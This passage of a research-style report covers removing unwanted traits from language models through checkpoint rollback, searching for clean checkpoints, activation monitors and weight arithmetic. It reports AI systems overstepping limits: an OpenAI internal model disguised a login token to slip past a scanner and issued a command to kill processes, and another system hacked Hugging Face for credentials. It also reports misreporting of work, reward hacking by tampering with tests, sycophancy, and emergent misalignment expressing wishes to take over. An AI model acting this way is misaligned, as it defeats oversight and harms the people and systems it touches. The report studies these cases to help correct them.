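Each day the problem goes undiscovered adds a day of repeated training, whereas wider spacing adds at most one interval between checkpoints. In this example, saving weekly instead of daily adds three days of repeated training. For the model with eight billion weights described earlier, it would also reduce the storage for full checkpoints from 11.2 terabytes to about 1.6. Monthly saving requires much more repeated training because the model had already trained on the bad data by the day 60 checkpoint, so the developer has to return to day 30. In most cases, testing more often will avoid more repeated training than saving more often.

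Deleting old checkpoints can greatly increase the amount of retraining needed. If the training program keeps only the five newest daily checkpoints, it deletes the one from day 59 at the end of day 64. A developer who discovers the problem after that has to start again from day 1.

Once pretraining has ended, a delay in discovering a trait does not add to the pretraining that the developer has to repeat. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning build on the pretrained weights, so the developer has to repeat those stages too, along with the tests before release.

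The example assumes that the bad data entered on one day. If it is scattered through the run, the first piece is likely to come early, and exact replay has to repeat everything from that point on. When *m* pieces are placed at random, that is *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run on average. In the 100-day run, one bad document means repeating 50 days on average, and 20 mean repeating about 95. In the Pythia 2.8B test, the first affected update was the third of 1,266, and the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

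A developer who wants to remove a habit often doesn't need to erase all influence of the data that caused it. Bourtoule and colleagues did not study deliberately poisoned data because correcting it requires only that the damage disappear, which is a much weaker requirement. Similarly, a developer could restart from day 59 even if a few bad documents had come earlier, provided that tests on the day-59 model did not detect the habit.

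### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

When a model trains on fixed text, the examples exist before the run begins, so a log of their order is enough to replay it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it trains on. If a developer corrects a reward signal at step 60, the weights after that step differ slightly from those in the original run, so the model writes different responses at step 61, and the corrected run drifts further from the original with every step.

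The developer could instead rescore the old run's stored responses with the corrected signal. That keeps the data fixed, but the model was already acquiring the trait when it wrote them. If the trait was a fondness for goblins, many of the responses would mention goblins, and there might be few good ones to reward.

Tasks that use tools add another difficulty, because the model's behaviour depends on the state of the websites or company computers it is using, and a developer can't always recreate that state. When OpenAI reran some of its internal model's sessions to test new safeguards, it noted that a rerun might not lead to the same misbehaviour, because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environment perfectly.

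Reproducing the original run exactly matters less if the developer only wants a model without the trait. But the developer learns less from an inexact rerun about what caused the trait. Two runs with the same rewards can turn out differently by chance, so the trait may be missing from the new run for reasons other than the corrected signal. To find out, the developer would have to train several times with the original signal and several times with the corrected one.

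### Models that OpenAI paused, retrained or shelved

A developer can correct a model without restoring an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with the internal model that posted to GitHub. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for long periods, and it kept finding ways around obstacles. In one task it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, so it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program was running.

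OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests and trained it further. Its models remembered instructions less well as sessions grew longer, and training on that skill kept the model within bounds for longer. The company also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. In the reruns, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access. It judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity, including a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI does not say whether the further training began from the model's latest weights or from an earlier checkpoint.

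OpenAI also trained forward with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Business Today reported that, during internal testing, one of the company's AI systems had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and accessed credentials there. OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. In its safety overview, the company described Astra as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and credited changes at several stages, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

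On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

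Jain also said that GPT-6.1 had improved on "laziness". The improvement and the fault may be connected, since a model that gives up less easily has more chances to overstep, as OpenAI had seen with its internal model. If the same rewards produced both, removing those rewards would also bring back some of the laziness.

OpenAI had not released the model, so it had no users to move back, but it still had to choose where to restart training. Engadget reported that it planned to reuse the base model. This avoids repeating any pretraining, which would save all 100 days in the 100-day example, but loses whatever the model learned in later stages. OpenAI could instead have continued from GPT-6 Astra, which it had recently rated well on staying within its scope. That would have kept more of the earlier work, but also any milder form of the fault already in Astra.

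OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after the announcement. That would be a short time for a new pretraining run, so the timing fits the plan to reuse the base model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. That step limits what a model can do to outside systems during training, whatever its tendencies. Bloomberg does not report which checkpoint OpenAI started from, or whether GPT-6.2 is more honest about its work than GPT-6.1 was.

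## Finding the last version without the trait

A developer who wants to remove a trait by restoring a checkpoint has to find the latest one without the trait, because going back further discards useful training. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it had only a few released versions to choose from and restored the previous one, which was already sycophantic. A long training run can leave hundreds or thousands of checkpoints, and testing them all would be expensive.

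### Binary search

The quickest method is *binary search*. Suppose a run left 1,024 checkpoints and the last one shows the trait. The developer tests checkpoint 512. If it shows the trait, the trait began there or earlier; otherwise, it began later. Each test rules out half the remaining candidates, so ten tests are enough to find the first affected checkpoint.

A binary search works only if the trait, once present, stays in every later checkpoint. Suppose it appears at checkpoint 200, disappears at 400 and returns for good at 800. The developer tests checkpoint 512, doesn't find the trait, and so searches only later checkpoints, ending at 799. That checkpoint is free of the trait, but the developer never learns about the earlier episode, which may have left the model more likely to acquire the trait again.

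Binary search also needs a reliable test. If each test is wrong 5% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). One early mistake can put the result far off. If the trait began at checkpoint 300 but the test of checkpoint 512 misses it, the search moves to the later half. Every further test correctly finds the trait, and the developer concludes that it began at 513.

A binary search always ends with two neighbouring checkpoints, one that passed the test and one that failed. If only one verdict in the search was wrong, it was the verdict on one of these two, so the developer can catch the mistake by testing both again. Another option is to run every test three times and accept the majority result, which raises the chance that all ten verdicts are correct to 93% but takes 30 tests.

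A more economical method keeps a probability for each of the 1,024 possible starting points. The developer tests the checkpoint that splits the total probability in half, then raises the probability of every starting point that fits the result and lowers the rest. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) gives the number of tests as roughly

log₂ n / (1 − H(p)),

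where n is the number of checkpoints, p is the error rate of a test, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how much information the errors destroy. With 1,024 checkpoints and a 5% error rate, the formula gives 14 tests. With a 20% error rate it gives 36. The real number is somewhat higher, because *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) adds terms that grow with the certainty the developer wants.

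The formula assumes that every test has the same error rate. When a trait grows slowly, errors are most common near its start, where an affected checkpoint hardly differs from a clean one. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers this harder case, in which the chance of a positive test rises along the sequence.

### How many answers a test needs

A single answer rarely reveals a trait, because most traits show up in only some of a model's answers. To test a checkpoint, the developer collects many answers and compares the rate of, say, flattery with the rate in an older version. The number of answers needed from each is approximately

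7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power).

| Rate in the old version | Rate in the tested checkpoint | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 100 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
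| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |

Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate at ten checkpoints therefore takes about 23,000 answers, all of which must be graded. The search is still unreliable, because with 80% power each affected checkpoint has a 20% chance of being judged free of the trait. If five of the ten tests fall on affected checkpoints, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is less than a third. Raising the power to 95% takes about 3,800 answers per checkpoint.

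These figures also hold only if the answers are independent, but answers to rewordings of the same question tend to agree. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had an AI model write six versions of each question and counted the six as one unit when calculating the uncertainty. When Kaplan compared two samples from the same unchanged model, they typically differed by about three percentage points on questions about self-interest. In 2 of 40 such comparisons the difference looked statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce.

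With 30 questions in six versions each, Kaplan could detect a change of about three points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. In models with more variable answers, he could detect only changes of 6.5 to 11 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the AI grader, so asking more questions would improve the test more than using a better grader would.

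More questions don't help if the test misses the trait in the same way every time. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data and measured how often the model declined chances to gain resources or influence it didn't need. This table gives the change, in percentage points, from a version trained only on correct advice:

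| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The columns use the same weights and differ only in the reasoning setting. A developer searching with reasoning on would have placed the start of the trait between 75% and 90%, but with reasoning off, the model was already 15 points worse at 50%. Developers should therefore test checkpoints in every setting users can choose. Kaplan studied two small models, and only Qwen can reason, so it is unclear whether reasoning masks the change as much in larger models.

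### Finding the start of a slow rise

When a trait grows slowly, neighbouring checkpoints differ too little for a practical test to detect. The developer can run a small test on each of several checkpoints spread across training, then analyse the results together using *change-point* methods, which are statistical techniques for finding where a series begins to behave differently.

As an invented example, suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers from each of eight checkpoints and counts the flattering ones. The average count is 15.5. The developer subtracts it from each count and keeps a running total of the differences, a method known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

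| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 9 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 27 |
| Difference from the average | −6.5 | −3.5 | −5.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Running total | −6.5 | −10.0 | −15.5 | −20.0 | −20.5 | −18.0 | −11.5 | 0.0 |

The running total falls when the counts are below average and rises when they are above it. Its lowest point, after checkpoint 5, is the best place to divide the series in two. No two neighbouring checkpoints differ by more than chance could explain. But the first four together have 42 flattering answers in 4,000 and the last four have 82, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors.

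That comparison somewhat overstates the evidence because the developer decided where to look after seeing the counts. Shuffling the counts is a fairer check. Only 1 in 56 of the possible orders gives a running total as low as −20.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

The running total is almost as low after checkpoint 4, so the data do not show exactly when the change happened. It may have been gradual, since the count rises by three to five answers at every checkpoint after the fourth. A line that stays flat and then slopes upward describes this better than a single step, and its bend estimates when the rise began.

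The developer still has to decide how much of the trait is tolerable. Suppose the limit is 1.5%. Checkpoint 5 showed the trait in 1.5% of 1,000 answers, but its true rate could be from about 0.9% to 2.5%. A cautious developer would return to checkpoint 4 or earlier, or collect more answers from checkpoint 5.

Change-point methods can give false positives when applied to checkpoints. Each checkpoint inherits nearly all its weights from the one before, so an accidental shift in one can persist in the next few and look like the start of a trend. Repeating the run with a different random seed, which changes the chance elements of training, would show whether the shift happens again.

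### Whether misalignment appears suddenly

Binary search suits a trait that appears suddenly, and change-point methods suit one that develops gradually. The best evidence on which pattern is more common comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's outputs then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

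In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on 5,400 code examples, saved checkpoints and had each one complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". An AI grader scored three completions of each sentence. The researchers called a model misaligned if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

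Misalignment appeared in both training runs for only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved normally until step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. By step 8 it had already learned 93% of the coding skill, so a developer could restore that checkpoint and lose very little of the skill. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, models had learned an average of 93% of the skill by the last safe checkpoint.

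In two runs that differed only in their random seeds, the last safe checkpoint of Qwen3-235B was at step 24 in one and step 12 in the other, so developers can't assume that a trait will appear at the same step in every run. The true last safe checkpoints were probably somewhat earlier, because a checkpoint counted as safe if 720 completions showed no significant difference, and a test of that size can miss a small difference.

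Results were much worse when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and none had a safe checkpoint that kept 90% of it. Bad medical advice overlaps with the test's questions about harm, so the models learned the task and the trait together. Such a run still had a last clean checkpoint, but it had learned too little to be worth restoring.

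Other researchers doubt that the change is as sudden as early studies suggested. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that the weights turn sharply in a new direction as misalignment sets in. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for that turn while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saved a checkpoint every five steps and found only one abrupt turn, around step 200 of the first phase. The turns in the weights did not consistently match the changes in behaviour.

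The same experiment shows that a trait can disappear and return within a run. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, risky training could misalign the recovered model again. In an earlier version, the safe answers were much longer, and the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky training. Most of that rapid recovery vanished once the lengths matched. The trait's return violates the first assumption of binary search, although few real training runs would alternate neatly between good and bad data.

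Grading can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if an AI grader scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment. If a model's typical score fell steadily from 90 to 20, the rate of misaligned answers would stay near zero for most of the decline and then jump. They also tested 400 answers per checkpoint, enough to detect a rise from 1% to about 4% but not a much smaller one.

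The training method matters too. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning increased the "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. Two other methods, one of which penalises a model for departing from a reference model, caused almost no change however long training lasted.

### Reading traits from the model's activations

Collecting thousands of answers at every checkpoint is slow. A faster method is to examine the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. A *persona vector* is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a program can extract this direction from a written description of the trait.

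The program runs the model under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it, then subtracts the second set of average activations from the first. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this example uses two. If the averages are (5, 4) with the trait and (2, 0) without it, the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score a checkpoint, the program multiplies each of its average activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A checkpoint at (1, 1) scores 1.4 and a later one at (2, 3) scores 3.6, so the model has moved 2.2 units towards the trait.

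Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used this approach to monitor four open models during fine-tuning. They built directions for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far it had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs then used the seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6%.

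They then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from held-out training data. It missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints that were above 6% and raised false alarms on 5 of the other 251. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and raised 64 false alarms. One reason to track several traits is that harmless training also moves a model. In one comparison, fine-tuning Llama on safe advice about extreme sports moved it 72% as far as fine-tuning it on dangerous advice did, but safe advice produced almost no misaligned answers in any of the four models.

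The monitor reduced the amount of testing needed but gave little early warning. Among 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide which checkpoints should get a full behavioural test.

It also worked poorly outside the conditions it was calibrated for. It was calibrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and it missed about 22% of misaligned checkpoints in runs that trained all the weights. It was also unreliable when training started from a model that was already misaligned, which is a serious limitation for a developer who suspects that the fault came from a parent model.

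Persona vectors are harder to use across pretraining because their directions change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that in Apertus the vectors for different traits were distinct at the first available checkpoint but kept changing and settled only towards the end. A vector taken from the finished model can therefore give a misleading measure of a trait in an early checkpoint.

The textbook also describes a preventive use. Developers can add the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't have to shift its own weights in that direction to fit the data. If this works, developers have less of the trait to remove by rollback.

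### Misalignment after reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, misalignment can follow from *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in real coding exercises also became misaligned on six unrelated evaluations. According to Kaplan's summary of the work, further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chats, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent. Developers who tested only chats when searching for the last clean checkpoint could therefore have accepted a misaligned one.

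*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple, openly available coding environment, with four or five training runs for each setting. Cheating made the models more misaligned. Training in an environment where cheating did not work reduced the misalignment, and so did *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, to keep it from learning a broader lesson. The researchers also trained models on invented documents meant to implant a belief that would stop cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour. Behavioural tests suggested that the models had adopted the belief, but the misalignment spread anyway.

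Signs of the problem can appear inside a model before it starts cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured an internal signal for the tendency to cheat at every saved checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run. The signal rose about 40 steps before cheating did and about 45 steps before misalignment on unrelated questions. It also explained 77% of the variation in misalignment across checkpoints, but that is weak evidence by itself because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. The order in which they rose is more informative.

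If this result holds for other models, the last checkpoint without visible misalignment is the wrong one to restore, because the model has already started to change by then. A developer would have to go back at least another 45 steps in such a run.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked colleagues to add them to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, and it says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

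An ordinary test before release would probably have missed the rise. OpenAI has not published how common the words were, but if one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1, detecting a 175% rise would take about 96,000 answers from each version by the formula above. A company can find that many in its records of real conversations, but only after release.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from the Nerdy personality, whose responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as those in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not, and the reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately.

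This left a third of the mentions unexplained. The team tracked the words throughout training, with and without the Nerdy instruction, and found that the habit had spread beyond the rewarded samples.

Reusing the models' answers as training data probably reinforced the habit. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

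OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, so it relied on an instruction in Codex for that model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

Binary search would have been little help in finding the cause. At best it would have identified GPT-5.1, or an earlier model, as the first release with the goblin habit, and each release included many changes. OpenAI found the cause by comparing answers under different conditions within the same model. Restoring an old version would not have been sensible either, because it would have undone several generations of improvement to fix a verbal tic. If the company had resumed training from a checkpoint without the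 habit, using the same reward and data, the habit would probably have returned.

### Frozen bacteria and the potential for a trait

Biologists have studied the same problem in an experiment that uses frozen bacteria as checkpoints. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day his team moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The team freezes a sample every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and let it evolve again.

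The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and much more citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes how one population evolved to use it. Bacteria that grew weakly on citrate appeared just before generation 31,500. Shortly after generation 33,000, stronger citrate-users multiplied until the population was several times its former size.

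Blount (2011) recounts in his doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, how in January 2003 a colleague noticed that the flask had become unusually cloudy. Contamination had caused every previous case, so the team ended the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. The frozen sample already contained citrate-users, but too few to make the liquid cloudy, so the restored checkpoint had the trait without its visible sign.

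The late appearance of the trait had two possible explanations. It might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any of the populations. Or it might have needed earlier mutations, so that only the descendants of bacteria with those mutations could make the final change. Blount tested these explanations by replaying evolution from samples frozen at different times. If the first were right, bacteria from every period would be equally likely to produce citrate-users, and if the second were right, only those from later periods would.

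He found no citrate-users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced them significantly more often, though still rarely. One or more early mutations had therefore raised the chance of acquiring the trait long before any bacterium showed it, which biologists call *potentiation*. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that after 30 years citrate use had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations.

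Language models may have a similar gap between the potential for a trait and the trait itself. When Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training Qwen3-235B before misalignment became visible, the model answered ordinary questions normally, but it behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1, stopped in the same way, did no worse than a copy trained on secure code. Ordinary questions would not have revealed this difference between the two models.

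### What a clean checkpoint is worth if the trait returns

A trait can come back after a developer resumes training from a checkpoint that passed every test. The test may have missed a trait that was already there, as Kaplan's did when reasoning was on. The checkpoint may lack the trait but be unusually ready to acquire it, like the later bacteria. Or the checkpoint may be fine, and the new training may create the trait. This last possibility is not remote, since *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward and enough optimisation can produce reward hacking in an otherwise well-behaved model.

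Rolling back further helps in the first two cases but not in the third, where the developer must change the data or the rewards. The developer can find out which case applies by replaying training several times from the same checkpoint, leaving the suspected cause in some runs and removing it from others.

| Cause left in | Cause removed | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait returns | Trait stays away | The suspected cause is needed to produce the trait | Restart from this checkpoint without it |
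| Trait returns | Trait returns | The checkpoint already carries the trait or its potential, or another cause remains | Repeat the test from an older checkpoint |
| Trait stays away | Trait stays away | The trait arises rarely, or the test misses it | Run more replays and use a different test |

If the trait returns when training resumes from every older checkpoint, including the earliest, the cause is almost certainly in the remaining training. If it returns only from checkpoints after a certain point, something before that point prepared the model for it, just as early mutations prepared the bacteria.

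Bacteria evolve differently in each replay because mutations are random, but a training run restored with its full state and the same data repeats itself. To estimate how likely the trait is to return, the developer has to change the random seed or the order of the data between replays. One successful run proves little. Even if the trait stays away in 20 runs out of 20, its true rate of return could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

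Twenty replays are practical for a short fine-tuning run but not for months of pretraining, where they may be unnecessary anyway. The internal patterns behind sycophancy form in the first fraction of a percent of pretraining, so any checkpoint with useful skills probably already has the potential for it. For a trait like this, a developer has to judge a checkpoint by how the model behaves after the training that comes next.

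## Partial reversal by arithmetic on model weights

When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it chose a version that still flattered users, because going back further would have lost too many other improvements. A partial reversal aims to undo the part of an update that causes the trait and keep its other changes. Most methods add, subtract or average the weights of saved models, so they don't need the rest of the training state.

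### Interpolation and task vectors

The simplest method is *interpolation*, a weighted average of the old and new models:

mixed model = (1 − a) × old + a × new.

A program applies the formula to each weight separately. With a = 1 the new model is unchanged, with a = 0 it is rolled back completely, and with a = 0.5 every weight is halfway between its old and new values.

A *task vector* is the full list of differences between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

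task vector = tuned weights − starting weights.

Adding the vector to the starting model produces the tuned one. Subtracting it from a model, which researchers call *negation*, should make the model worse at whatever the fine-tuning taught. The developer can multiply the vector by a number, the *strength*, to control how much of it to add or subtract.

Subtracting part of a model's own update is the same as interpolation. If the developer removes a fraction b of the update, the result is

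new − b × (new − old) = (1 − b) × new + b × old,

which is the first formula with a = 1 − b. Removing 30% of the update therefore gives a mixture of 70% new and 30% old. The skills and the trait both shrink in the same proportion, because the update contains both.

To treat them differently, the developer needs a vector for the trait alone. One way to get it is to train a separate copy of the old model on examples of the trait, such as flattering answers, and subtract the old model's weights from the copy's. The developer then subtracts this vector from the new model's weights.

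### An example with two axes

Suppose a model's weights could move in only two directions, one for skill and one for an unwanted trait. The old model is at (0, 0). An update moves it to (4, 3), adding 4 units of skill and 3 of the trait. The separate copy, trained on examples of the trait, ends at (1, 3). It has gained a little skill because training on even flattering answers makes a model somewhat better at writing answers.

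| Method | Calculation | Skill | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the update | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 |
| Full rollback | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway back | 0.5 × (0, 0) + 0.5 × (4, 3) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Subtract the trait vector | (4, 3) − (1, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Interpolation can only move the model along the straight line between the old and new versions, so removing the whole trait also removes all the skill. Subtracting the trait vector removes the trait and lowers skill by one unit.

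Real models have billions of weights, and no single one represents skill or flattery. Their behaviour is also not linear in the weights, so equal changes to the weights can have unequal effects. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by two weights, u and v, much as successive layers of a real network do. With u = v = 1 the output equals the input, and with u = v = 3 it is nine times the input. Halfway between, at u = v = 2, the output is four times the input, whereas averaging the other two outputs would give five times.

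The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the network. Lowering u by 1 reduces the multiplier by 1 in the first of these models and by 3 in the second.

The positions in the two-axis example therefore describe the weights and give only a rough idea of the behaviour. The halfway model might keep nearly all the skill and little of the trait, or the reverse. The trait vector's effect is also uncertain, because the developer measured the vector on a copy of the old model and subtracts it from the new one. If it acts 50% more strongly on the new model, the corrected model will behave as if it were at (2.5, −1.5), with less skill than planned and the opposite of the trait. Such a model might contradict users who are right. The developer has to test the corrected model, because the arithmetic can't predict its behaviour.

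### Early results on images and toxic text

Interpolation between an old and a new model became widely known through work on image recognition. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that can sort images into categories it was never specifically trained on. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five sets of less standard images, including sketches and unusual photographs, from 73.4% to 68.6%.

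The halfway model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other five sets, beating both the old and the new model on both measures. A likely reason emerged from a simpler version of the experiment, which fine-tuned only the last layer. The old model was more confident on most of the unusual images and the new one on the standard images, so each tended to prevail on the images it handled better.

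This was an easier problem than removing a trait, since the developer wanted to keep what both models did well. Wortsman and colleagues also tested only image classification, and an even mixture wasn't best for every model. For one larger model, they used a weighted average, with 80% on the fine-tuned weights and 20% on the original ones.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tested whether negating them reduces unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They had each version write 1,000 texts and used a program to count the toxic ones. To check for general damage, they measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on Wikipedia articles.

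| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Copy trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the toxic vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original trained further on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Original changed by a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtracting the toxicity vector from GPT-2's weights reduced toxicity more than further training on non-toxic comments did, and it damaged the model less. A random vector had no effect, so the result depended on the direction of the change and not just its size. GPT-2 had presumably learned its toxicity in pretraining, so there was no clean checkpoint to return to. Subtraction may therefore help where rollback can't, if the developer can train a copy of the model to show the trait.

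The same researchers also made CLIP forget image tasks such as recognising cars or traffic signs. Average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, so any change that large may cause the same loss.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Much of the later work deals with the opposite problem, in which an update removes a trait the developer wanted. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and customers then fine-tune those models for narrower jobs. Yang, Tao and colleagues found in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new data is harmless. After they fine-tuned Mistral 7B to write computer commands, it answered 21.3% of 700 harmful questions, compared with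 11.7% before.

A *safety vector* is the difference in weights between a model with safety training and a version without it. Adding this vector to a customer's fine-tuned model should restore its refusals. Safety training takes substantial resources, but a small amount of harmful data can undo it. *LSSF* (2026) therefore obtains the vector by fine-tuning the safe model to answer harmful questions and reversing the sign of the resulting weight change. It then extracts the vector's low-rank part, a small number of directions that account for its safety effect, and adds only that part to the customer's model.

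One reason to add less than the whole vector is that changing every weight can harm the skill the customer paid for. Yang and colleagues limited the change by restoring only some of the weights. They used 256 harmful prompts to measure how far fine-tuning had shifted the internal pattern that makes a model refuse. They then calculated which weights would reduce this shift if moved toward their original values, and copied those values back from the original model. Finally, they undid some of the copies to protect the customer's task.

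The method was tested on 125 fine-tuned models, which combined five starting models, five tasks and five levels of contamination with harmful examples. On average, the share of harmful questions the models answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and performance on the customers' tasks fell by 2.93%. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B answered 4.6% and 11.7% of the harmful questions. Some corrected models may therefore refuse more often than the originals did, which would be a fault if they also refused harmless questions.

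Another method needs no training on the fine-tuned model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the direction associated with refusal in the original model and writes it into the fine-tuned weights in a single calculation. It presents evidence that this direction carries over between different fine-tuned versions of the same model, which would also help a developer correct many derived models at once.

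These results are encouraging for partial reversal, but a customer's fine-tuning is usually short and leaves the model close to the original. The developer also knows which earlier version had the desired behaviour. Neither condition holds when a trait has grown over several releases.

### Taking the vector from an earlier checkpoint

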